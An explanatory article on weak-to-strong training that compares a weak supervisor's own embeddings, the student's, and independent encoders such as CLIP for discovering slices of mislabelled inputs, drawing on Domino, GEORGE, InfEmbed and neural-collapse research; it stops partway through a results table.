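# Which model's embedding space best reveals where a weak supervisor's labels are wrong

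## What does it mean for an embedding space to reveal a supervisor's errors?

Weak-to-strong training is used when nobody can supply enough reliable labels for a machine-learning model. A less capable model, the weak supervisor, labels a large dataset, and a more capable model, the student, trains on those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and if we knew which ones, we could drop them, correct them or send them to an expert. One way to look for them is to represent each input as a point in an embedding space and see where the mistakes gather. Several models could supply that space, and they do not all arrange the inputs in the same way.

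Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this setting at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which humans must supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels to make the supervisor, collected its predictions on fresh examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those predictions. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers. If the supervisor has 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it is 0.5. On standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

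Part of the shortfall comes from students copying their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students repeat some of the mistakes. Better training methods can help a lot. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap between a pair of small Qwen models, and Claude agents then recovered 0.97. The improvement did not carry over to production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

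Finding a supervisor's wrong labels requires a gold set, which is a small set of inputs with trusted labels. If the gold set has 300 inputs and the supervisor is right 90% of the time, it reveals about 30 mistakes, and the task is to use those 30 to find the thousands of mistakes among the unchecked labels. Gold labels can also be wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) selected a supervisor's most trustworthy answers to chess puzzles, then replaced the 4.73% that the dataset marked as wrong with the dataset's own answers. Students trained on the altered set did slightly worse, because some of the answers marked as wrong were strong moves.

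### Why an average error rate is not enough

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 photographs "cat" and 100 of them show dogs. A gold set would put the error rate for this label at about 10%, but that doesn't help us choose which photographs to discard. Discarding at random would remove about nine good labels for every bad one. If 100 of the photographs show snow, and 82 of those show dogs, discarding the snowy ones removes 82 bad labels and 18 good ones. That leaves 18 errors among 900 labels, or 2%.

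Error rates per class can still be useful when mistakes depend only on the class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used a small trusted set to estimate a table of probabilities C<sub>ij</sub>, the chance that an input of true class i carries the label j. They estimated row i by averaging the predicted probabilities of a classifier, trained on the untrusted labels, over the trusted examples of class i. They then trained a new model with the table built into its loss to account for the expected mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this cut the error, averaged over several types and strengths of corruption, from 42.6% to 6.9%. But Hendrycks and colleagues had made the corrupted labels by drawing them at random from such a table, so every photograph of a dog had the same chance of being labelled a cat,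 whether or not it showed snow.

Weak supervisors' errors are seldom uniform. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes noise that is random, noise that depends on the class, and noise that also depends on the input's features. Burns and colleagues place weak-label errors in the last group, calling them "instance-dependent" and much harder to address than uniform noise. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models' labels for graph data, and attributes the difficulty of this noise to errors that favor a few plausible wrong classes, depending on how uncertain each input is.

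*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a dangerously misleading average. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87 (AUC is a ranking score, worked through below, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Its AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain but only 0.77 for those without one. The drain is the treatment, so the classifier did worst on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. The overall score largely hid this because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

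### From embeddings to error slices

An embedding is the vector of numbers a model uses to represent an input, usually taken from the last layer before the output. Inputs that the model treats as similar get similar vectors, and all the vectors form its embedding space. One model may place photos of dogs in snow far from photos of other dogs, while another mixes them in with photos of cats.

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model being audited errs unusually often. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) requires the error rate on inputs with the property to be far higher than on inputs of the same class without it. A high error rate alone does not make a slice. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification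 Models* that a random sample of misclassified images has a high error rate, but its images may have nothing else in common.

Slice discovery methods are algorithms that propose such groups. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Embed every input with a chosen encoder.
2. Group the embeddings with the help of the true labels and the audited model's predictions, so that groups rich in errors stand out.
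3. Inspect each group and describe what its members share.

Domino, their own method, shows how the error signal enters at the grouping step. Each slice j has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. An input with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ fits slice j in proportion to

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)<sup>γ</sup> × P(ŷ | j)<sup>γ</sup>

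and the algorithm adjusts the slices until they fit the whole dataset as well as it can manage. The exponent γ sets the weight of the error signal. At zero the labels drop out, and the slices are ordinary clusters of similar inputs. If γ is very large, position hardly counts and the slices turn into bins such as "dogs predicted to be cats", which is the per-class table again.

Other methods leave the labels out of the grouping formula. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average embedding of each class from the embeddings of its images, which shifts the emphasis from the main object to its surroundings, and then clusters the results. A vision-language model then uses five words to describe a collage of images from each cluster.

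To apply slice discovery to weak labels, one treats the weak supervisor as the audited model and its labels as the predictions. This application is an inference, since most slice discovery studies audit ordinary image classifiers and have plenty of true labels. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, uses validation sets of tens of thousands of examples. A gold set with 30 mistakes spread over five slices has an average of only six mistakes per slice. Outside the gold set, there are no true labels to put into the formula, so an unchecked input can be assigned to a slice only from its embedding and its weak label. The choice of embedding space therefore matters more here than in the published experiments.

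### The three candidate spaces

The weak supervisor's own embeddings take the least extra compute to get. As Uzunoğlu and colleagues note, the pass that produces a weak label also produces the hidden states, so saving them adds almost no compute. These embeddings are also a common choice in slice discovery. Plumb and colleagues list GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot as methods that cluster the audited model's representation. Using them requires access to the supervisor's activations, which is not available with a human labeller or a commercial model that returns only answers.

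Whoever trains the student normally has its weights, so they can usually get its embeddings. This requires running the larger model over the data and choosing when to do so, because the embeddings will change once the student trains on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong training should work because a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, and the supervisor need only elicit that knowledge. If so, the student's embeddings may separate inputs that the supervisor fails to distinguish. Burns and colleagues did not test this with slice discovery.

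An independent encoder is a model separate from both the supervisor and the student, used only to embed the inputs. The usual example is CLIP, which is trained to place images and their captions close together in one space. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that their method, Domino, needs only the audited model's predictions, so this approach works even when the supervisor's activations are unavailable. In their tests, CLIP embeddings also recovered known slices better on average than the classifier's own embeddings. Finding an encoder that suits the data can be difficult. They could use CLIP for photographs, but for recordings of brain activity they had to train their own encoder on recordings paired with clinical reports.

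### Concentrated, predictable or nameable

Researchers who compare embedding spaces sometimes define success differently. They may look for errors that are concentrated in some clusters, errors that a probe (a small classifier trained on the embeddings to predict whether an answer is correct) can detect, or errors that fall into groups a person can name. A space that does well by one of these measures may do badly by another.

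Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for clusters where the classifier's errors were concentrated. They ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k groups around k centres, on the lung classifier's last-layer features, using only the collapsed-lung cases. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. The clustering had roughly separated images with drains from those without, even though it had no information about drains. The same method failed on X-rays of limbs and joints. Metal hardware, which made abnormal cases easy to detect, appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

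To score a method properly, one has to know the true slices beforehand, and the surest way is to create them deliberately. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect neckties on photographs chosen so that neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together. It correctly rejected 99.1% of people without neckties overall, but only about half of the people without neckties who wore glasses. They then ran Domino and computed precision-at-10, the share of a proposed slice's ten highest-ranked members that belong to the true slice. All ten were people with glasses and no necktie, a score of 1.0. The measure is easy to interpret but lenient, because if the true slice has 500 members, a method can score 1.0 by ranking ten of them at the top, wherever it ranks the other 490.

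Discovery rate is a stricter measure. It is the share of a model's known error slices that a method recovers well enough to pass a precision threshold and a recall threshold. Plumb and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.8 in their tests on synthetic images and 0.5 on real photographs. Suppose a model has four error slices of 50 images each. A method proposes one group of 30 images, 27 of them from slice A, and another group of 20, 18 of them from slice A. Each group is 90% pure, which passes the precision threshold, and together they hold 45 of the slice's 50 images, which passes the recall threshold, so slice A counts as found. If the method also finds B and C but misses D, its discovery rate is 0.75.

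A probe doesn't need groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network on the supervisor's last-layer hidden state at the final word-piece of its answer, using questions with known answers, to score how likely each weak label was to be correct. The AUC of such a score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct labels score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct label scores higher in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report AUCs of 0.92 for general-knowledge questions, 0.91 for chess puzzles, and 0.83 and 0.84 for two sets of mathematics problems. The probe still worked well on a different benchmark of the same format, but got worse when the kind of task changed. A probe can also use a different model's hidden states, and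 *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses such probes to distinguish information any model could get from the question from information found only in the answering model's internal state.

Clusters and probes can disagree. If the wrong labels lie along one edge of every cluster, no cluster has an unusual error rate, yet a probe that finds the right direction can get an AUC close to 1. The reverse can also happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, half of them among the 100 questions about dates and the rest scattered at random among the other questions. A space that groups the date questions into one cluster recovers that slice perfectly. But a probe that detects only whether a question concerns dates gets an AUC of about 0.72, mainly because it cannot separate the 50 scattered wrong labels from the 850 right ones outside the slice.

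Names are harder to test, since a group can look coherent and still mislead. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought an object detector was failing. The researchers then gathered new images to match each description and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for random samples of errors. The number of images in a group that matched the description was not significantly related to whether the description was correct. Three people looking at the same group all gave the same description only a quarter of the time. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms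 are partly responsible, because they search for errors and so tend to pick the failures out of a larger set of images that the model mostly handles well.

Which kind of success matters depends on how the result will be used. Filtering weak labels before the student trains on them requires only a score for each label, which a probe can supply even if nobody knows why the labels are wrong. Someone who wants to collect more examples of the difficult kind, or tell an expert what to check, needs a description of the errors that also holds for inputs outside the gold set.

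## Why can a supervisor's own embeddings hide the inputs it gets wrong?

A weak supervisor that classifies inputs has an encoder, which turns each input into an embedding, and an output layer, which turns the embedding into a label. A mistake can start in either one, and this affects whether the supervisor's own embeddings can help us find it. If the encoder doesn't represent the feature that distinguishes two inputs, the inputs the supervisor gets wrong are mixed in with the ones it gets right, and no clustering can separate them. If the encoder represents the feature but the output layer gives it too little weight, the inputs it gets wrong may still form a separate group.

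### Errors in the encoder and errors in the output layer

Write h(x) for the embedding of input x. If h(x) = h(x′), then f(h(x)) = f(h(x′)) for every function f. The function could be a clustering rule, a probe or a much larger network. If the embedding is all it receives, it must treat the two inputs alike. The same limit holds on average over many inputs. Let E record whether a weak label is wrong, and let I(A; B) measure how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Then

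I(E; f(h(x))) ≤ I(E; h(x)) ≤ I(E; x)

Processing an embedding can make its information easier to use, but the data processing inequality means that processing can't recover information the embedding has lost.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 reviews positive, and 30 of those labels are wrong because the reviews are sarcastic. If the supervisor's embedding doesn't encode sarcasm, it may still cluster the reviews by topic or length. But if sarcasm is equally common across topics and lengths, each cluster will have an error rate of about 30%, apart from chance variation, and discarding any cluster will remove about seven correct labels for every three wrong ones. An embedding that encodes sarcasm would separate the 30 mislabelled reviews from the other 70.

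Now suppose the supervisor's embedding has two coordinates, one for how warm the words are and one for sarcasm. A sarcastic "Great, another delay" is at (0.9, 0.8) and a sincere "Great service" is at (0.9, 0.1). If the output layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0, both reviews score 0.9 and the supervisor labels them "positive". The error is the same as before, but the two kinds of review are far apart on the second coordinate, so ordinary clustering can separate them.

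From the labels alone, one can't tell these two supervisors apart. Most real cases probably fall between them, with the feature present but faint.

### How training for labels shrinks differences within a class

Training can make such features fainter. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using three network designs and seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. During this last phase, the embeddings of each class drew together around the class average. Papyan and his co-authors named the pattern neural collapse. A simple way to measure it is the ratio

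(average squared distance of embeddings from their class average) ÷ (average squared distance of class averages from the overall average)

which approaches zero as the classes shrink to points.

The class averages also spread out evenly. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/(C − 1). For two classes that is −1, so the averages lie in opposite directions. For ten classes it is −1/9, or about 96 degrees between every pair, so "dog" ends up as far from "cat" as from "truck". *Hypernym Bias* (2025) describes the resulting layer as having no information about how classes relate in a hierarchy.

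The usual training loss depends on an embedding only through the class scores that the output layer computes from it. Once the network predicts every training label correctly, the loss can still fall if the scores become more confident. The best position for an embedding is then the same for every member of its class, so a dog in snow has the same best position as any other dog. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) notes that earlier work proved this collapse optimal in a simplified model of training, in which each training embedding can move freely. That model leaves out the content of the inputs, which is one reason to check the prediction against real networks.

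If collapse were complete for the inputs a supervisor labels, slice discovery in the supervisor's own embedding space would be useless. Papyan and his co-authors found that a collapsed network assigns each input to the class with the nearest average embedding, so an input's position would reveal only its weak label. The clusters would be the predicted classes, and their error rates would be the per-class rates, which don't show which photographs to discard. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes such an encoder as too lossy to preserve information about the data.

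Supervised contrastive learning applies the same pressure more directly, because its loss falls when embeddings of the same class move together and those of different classes move apart. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that this often brings all embeddings in a class to one point, and offers guidelines for avoiding it.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, asked when the same thing happens to new inputs. Suppose the classes are dogs and cats, and each animal is either fluffy or not. For a linear model, they proved that every solution with the lowest possible loss merges fluffy and non-fluffy dogs in the training set. On new inputs, some of these solutions still separate the two kinds of dog almost perfectly, but in the solution with the smallest weights, no linear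 classifier can identify the fluffy dogs better than chance. In experiments, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, first separated all four groups and later merged the groups within each class. Xue and colleagues attribute the merging to gradient descent's tendency toward simple solutions. They also proved that the smallest-weight solution keeps the distinction if training adds an unsupervised loss, which pulls together only altered copies of the same input.

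### Collapse on held-out inputs and in earlier layers

A weak supervisor mostly labels inputs it wasn't trained on, so whether collapse extends to held-out inputs matters more than what happens in the training set.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained standard networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero, then compared the variation within classes on training and test images. The training images usually collapsed or came close, but the test images kept substantial variation in every setting. The researchers argue that full collapse onto the correct class averages is implausible for new inputs, because a network trained on ten images would then have to place every new image with its correct class.

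They also calculate how much full collapse would limit accuracy. Suppose a network learns to label ten kinds of photograph as either "animal" or "object", with five kinds under each label. If every new photograph lands on one of two points, the best possible accuracy at naming the original ten kinds is 20%, because the five kinds at each point can't be told apart.

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) had reached the opposite conclusion about two months earlier. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, summarize it as finding that collapse extends to test samples and even to new classes. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Hui and colleagues count it as collapse only if the variation vanishes as training continues on a training set of fixed size. Variation that only shrinks is still a problem for slice discovery, because a faint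 difference is harder to find with a few dozen known errors.

How far a network collapses also depends on its training. *The Sign Code* (2026) measured networks after 80 passes through a dataset of house-number photographs, and most had not collapsed. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) says that variation in the deepest layer typically decreases without exact collapse. Hui and colleagues note that a model trained for less than one full pass won't collapse at all, because it hasn't fitted its training set. This suggests that a language model fine-tuned only briefly to act as a supervisor would keep more variation within each class than these image classifiers do.

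The variation that survives collapse can still be informative. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the merged labels until its embeddings collapsed into five clusters. They reduced each cluster's embeddings to two dimensions and split them with k-means (k = 2). The resulting groups matched the original classes so well that a linear classifier trained on the reconstructed labels reached more than 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about as well as an ordinary network of the same design trained on all ten labels. The structure within the clusters was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

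This result is a reason to cluster embeddings within each predicted class, where the large distances between classes don't obscure small differences. It is weaker evidence that the embeddings capture subtle features. Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so a network that must recognize both needs features for each, but a supervisor can recognize most positive reviews without any feature for sarcasm.

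An earlier checkpoint of the supervisor may also be more useful than the final one. Yang and colleagues found that clusters matching the original classes appeared before those matching the training labels. Xue and colleagues similarly saw subclasses separate and then merge. Hui and colleagues trained networks on two broad classes, saved them at several stages and fine-tuned each on the finer classes, and the more collapsed checkpoints did worse. None of these groups looked for a supervisor's errors, so the benefit for slice discovery is an inference.

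Another option is to take the embedding from an earlier layer. The last layer is computed from the ones before it, so by the inequality above it can't contain more information about the input than they do. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that other researchers have found weaker collapse in intermediate layers.

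*Layer by Layer* (2025) compared every layer of three language models on a standard set of text-embedding tasks. Some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that intermediate layers also capture factual knowledge better. These tests measure general usefulness, and neither paper measured how well a layer isolates errors.

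Using even earlier layers has a drawback too. The first layer of a text model contains every word of a sarcastic review, but it doesn't group sarcastic reviews together. If the supervisor never detects the sarcasm, no layer will group these reviews, even though the early layers still contain the words needed to recognize it.

Some methods instead compress the last layer further. *CASPER* (2026) describes a slice discovery method by Olesen and colleagues that adds a small layer to the classifier and trains it on the original labels, so that the reduced embedding keeps what is relevant to the prediction. If the supervisor's mistakes come from ignoring a feature, this compression could remove any remaining trace of that feature.

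### What GEORGE found in classifiers' own features

The best-known evidence in favor of a model's own embeddings comes from GEORGE, a method that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, designed to find hidden subclasses. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way on broad classes, such as "land bird" and "water bird".
2. Take the embeddings from its last layer before the output and reduce their dimension.
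3. Cluster the embeddings separately within each true class, choosing the number of clusters automatically and splitting further to catch small groups.
4. Train a new classifier to minimize the loss of whichever cluster has the highest loss.

Sohoni and colleagues withheld the known subclasses in their four datasets from the method, then checked how well its clusters matched the subclasses on which the classifier did badly. Precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that the cluster contains. The figures are for the training data.

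| Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 among digits 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds photographed on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Blond men among blond people | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The clusters reached these levels in every run for the birds and the blond men, in 80% of runs for the digit, and in 70% for the lesions.

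These features clearly retained the subclasses. The researchers set out to find skin-lesion images without a colored patch, and the method unexpectedly split those images again by whether doctors had needed a biopsy. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy group.

Precision was only 0.14, meaning the cluster that captured most of the blond men had about six other people for every blond man. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's features with embeddings from BiT, an image encoder pretrained on a large separate dataset, precision rose to 0.93, although recall fell to 0.68. Retraining on the BiT clusters raised accuracy on the worst subclass to 87.3%, compared with 53.7% using the classifier's own features. On the other three datasets, the classifier's own features gave better results than BiT's embeddings.

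Sohoni and colleagues also explain why a classifier's own features should contain at least some of this information. If two subclasses of one true class had the same distribution of embeddings, the output layer would perform equally well on both, so a gap in accuracy means the distributions differ. Suppose there are 100 examples of each subclass, and the classifier gets 90 of the first and 60 of the second right. Dividing the examples into right and wrong gives a group of 150 that is 60% first subclass and a group of 50 that is 80% second subclass. This division separates the subclasses better when the accuracy gap is larger.

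This is consistent with the sarcasm example, where the embeddings revealed nothing, because the two cases compare different groups of inputs. Sohoni and colleagues compare inputs with the same true label. Among truly negative reviews, the supervisor's embeddings perfectly separate the sarcastic ones, which lie with the positive reviews, from the plainly negative ones. But someone checking weak labels doesn't know which reviews are truly negative, so they start with all the reviews labelled "positive", where the sarcastic reviews are mixed with the sincere ones. The argument guarantees separation within each true class, which the gold set can show, but not within a predicted class.

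The same distinction limits a second argument for using the supervisor's own embeddings. A model that relies on a misleading cue must encode that cue, or its predictions could not depend on it. Eyuboglu and colleagues use this to explain why classifiers' own activations came much closer to matching CLIP's performance on slices caused by a misleading correlation than on other slices.

Knowing which cue a weak supervisor relies on narrows the search for its wrong labels but doesn't always isolate them. The necktie classifier described earlier treated eyeglasses as a sign of a necktie. Suppose it labels 100 photographs "necktie", of which 30 show a tie and no glasses, 50 show both, and 20 show glasses and no tie. A space that encodes only glasses lets us set aside the 30 photographs without glasses, all of which are labeled correctly, and this raises the error rate among the rest from 20% to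 29%. To isolate the 20 wrong labels, the space must also encode whether there is a tie. A classifier trained to find ties will usually represent them to some extent, so its own embeddings may do better than a space that encodes only glasses, but its dependence on glasses doesn't guarantee this.

Some evidence from language models suggests that a supervisor's embeddings often retain useful information about which answers are wrong, even among inputs that get the same predicted answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained probes on a supervisor's last-layer states, and these separated right answers from wrong ones far better than chance. That would be impossible if wrong answers were always mixed evenly with right ones. However, a probe may be detecting the supervisor's general uncertainty, which would help filter labels without showing what the wrong ones have in common.

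### Grouping errors by the training examples behind them

An audit can use more than a model's activations. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, which groups test examples according to which training examples affected the model's predictions on them. The method aims to form groups in which the model is "wrong for the same reason".

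The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is an estimate of how much the loss on z would change if someone removed z′ and retrained the model. The standard approximation is

influence(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on z changes as each parameter changes, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Listing the influence of every training example would give each test example a vector as long as the training set. InfEmbed instead computes a short vector for each example, usually of 100 numbers, such that the dot product of two vectors gives the approximate influence. It then runs k-means on the vectors of the test examples.

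If we consider only the output layer and leave out H, the similarity of two test examples is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (h · h′)

Here y is the true label as a vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and h is the last-layer embedding. Two examples are similar if their embeddings point the same way and the model made the same kind of mistake on both.

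The first factor can separate sarcastic reviews from sincere ones, but only if we know the true labels. Suppose the supervisor gives all 100 reviews the same embedding and a 0.9 probability of being positive. With the classes in the order positive, negative, and the true label as y, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9) for a sarcastic review and (0.1, −0.1) for a sincere one. The first factor is then 1.62 for two sarcastic reviews and −0.18 for a sarcastic and a sincere one, so the two kinds separate completely. For an unchecked review we have only the weak label, and using "positive" as y gives (0.1, −0.1) every time, so the two kinds coincide again.

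This affects how much we can conclude from InfEmbed's results, since Wang and colleagues had true labels for every test example. They applied it to a news classifier that made 475 errors on 7,600 stories. Nine of the 25 clusters each had at least ten stories and an accuracy of 10% or less. Together they held 452 stories, of which the classifier had labelled only 3% correctly, so they contained over 90% of its errors. One cluster consisted of 45 business stories that the classifier had labelled "world", perhaps because they named countries. In another, the classifier had labelled most of the stories "business" when their true label was "science/technology", but many were about technology companies, so the "true" labels may have been wrong.

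InfEmbed also did well on benchmarks with known slices. It had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause of error, including 0.65 against 0.40 for rare subclasses in photographs. On a benchmark of synthetic images, it had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 against 0.85) but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 against 0.07). These comparisons change the clustering method along with the embedding, so they can't show that the gain came from the audited model's own information.

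For weak labels, InfEmbed has two more specific advantages. First, it can trace a cluster back to its cause. Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to every training X-ray of one age group, and the trained classifier then failed on unmarked X-rays of that group. InfEmbed found the failures, and about 80% of the training examples that contributed most to them carried the mark. Second, InfEmbed can use gradients from earlier layers, which depend on those layers' activations. Two reviews with the same last-layer embedding can therefore still get different influence embeddings, even if we use the weak label in place of the true one. It is untested whether that difference would separate right labels from wrong ones.

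The method requires the supervisor's training data as well as its weights, so it is harder to apply than methods that need only activations. Wang and colleagues also warn that the validation set must include the kind of error being sought. More often than not, a gold set of 300 inputs will contain no examples of a kind of error that affects one input in 500.

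## Do independent encoders find known error slices better than own embeddings?

A fair comparison of embedding spaces needs known error slices and the same clustering algorithm for every embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran an early large test of this kind, using Domino on 1,235 classifiers they had trained to have particular weaknesses. On photographs, embeddings from two independent encoders recovered the known slices considerably better than the classifiers' own last-layer embeddings did. But these classifiers differ from a typical weak supervisor in ways that may put their own embeddings at a disadvantage.

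### How the benchmark creates error slices

Each setting in the benchmark has a labelled dataset, a classifier trained on it, and annotations showing which inputs belong to the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues started with four sources of data: CelebA (over 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes), ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in a hierarchy of classes), MIMIC-CXR (377,110 chest X-rays), and 12-second EEG recordings of brain activity, used to detect seizures. They then altered the training data to create one of three types of slice:

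- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class, so the classifier can ignore it at little cost to its training loss.
- A correlation slice contains the inputs that break a pattern in the training data, such as people who wear glasses but no necktie when the two usually appear together.
- A noisy-label slice is a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the training labels are wrong.

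For correlation slices, the researchers chose a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8 and sampled the data to match it. Suppose they want 1,000 photographs, 500 with neckties and 500 with glasses. With no correlation, about 250 photographs would show both. A correlation of 0.6 requires 400 with both, 400 with neither, 100 with only a necktie and 100 with only glasses, and the last two groups form the slice.

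A setting counted only if the classifier's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere. More than half of the settings have correlation slices:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A trained classifier may also have weaknesses that nobody annotated, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added settings with synthetic models, which simulate a classifier's predictions. For each input, they drew a predicted probability from a distribution that depended only on the true label and whether the input was in the slice. On photographs, the simulated predictions were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. The errors outside the slice were random, so there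 was probably no other slice to find.

A synthetic model never processes the image, so it has no embeddings of its own. These settings can compare CLIP with another encoder, but comparing either with the audited model's own embeddings requires the trained classifiers.

### How Domino combines embeddings with errors

Domino chooses its slices by maximizing

Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> F<sub>ij</sub>

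where i runs over the inputs, j runs over the slices, and F<sub>ij</sub> is the product given earlier for how well input i fits slice j. The embeddings in each slice have a Gaussian distribution with a separate spread for each coordinate, and the model assumes that within a slice, the embedding, the true label and the prediction are independent of one another.

The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, repeatedly calculates the probability that each input belongs to each slice, then uses those probabilities as weights to update the slices' centres, spreads and class proportions. Eyuboglu and colleagues first tried starting from k-means clusters, but the resulting slices mixed errors with correct predictions, so they instead started each slice with inputs that nearly all had the same combination of true and predicted label. They fitted 25 slices and kept those in which the true labels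 and the predictions differed most.

They set γ, the exponent that weights the error signal, to 10. They also reduced long embeddings to 128 coordinates, all of which affect the fit, so 10 is less high than it sounds. Suppose two slices have the same size and spread, and the input is a dog that the classifier labels "cat". In slice A, 90% of the inputs are dogs and 90% of the predictions are "cat". In slice B, both figures are 50%. With γ = 1, the true label and the prediction together multiply the odds of A over B by (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 3.24. With γ = 10, they multiply the odds by 3.24<sup>10</sup>, or about 127,000.

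If the input's embedding is one standard deviation from A's centre on each of the 128 coordinates, but only 0.8 from B's, its position favours B by e<sup>128 × (1 − 0.64) ÷ 2</sup>, or about 10 billion to 1, and the input goes to B. Many small differences in position can outweigh even a strong error signal, so changing the encoder can change the slices a great deal.

### What happened when only the embeddings changed

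Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the last-layer embeddings of trained photograph classifiers with embeddings from CLIP and from BiT, the image encoder in the GEORGE experiments. CLIP and BiT performed equally well, and both beat the classifiers' own embeddings by nearly 15 percentage points in mean precision-at-10, which means that on average about one and a half more of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to the true slice.

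The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, which make up 520 of the 984 photograph settings. If the average counts every setting equally, the gap for the other two types must be larger than 15 points. Similarly, on chest X-rays, the classifiers' own embeddings were the worst of five options for rare and noisy-label slices but competitive for correlation slices. For EEG recordings, an encoder trained on recordings paired with neurologists' reports also did better than a seizure classifier's embeddings.

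A classifier has to encode any cue it relies on, but correlation slices are also easy to find without embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested a baseline that groups inputs by their true and predicted labels, and it outperformed Domino with CLIP on correlation slices in photographs. For example, if a classifier treats glasses as a sign of a necktie, most of the people it wrongly labels "necktie" will be wearing glasses.

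This shortcut requires true labels, which a weak supervisor's unchecked data doesn't have. The choice of embedding space may therefore matter more for finding correlation slices in weakly labeled data than it did in this benchmark, though Eyuboglu and colleagues didn't test that.

With synthetic models, encoders trained with text did better than those trained without it in all three kinds of data:

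| Data | Encoder trained with text | Precision-at-10 | Comparison encoder | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
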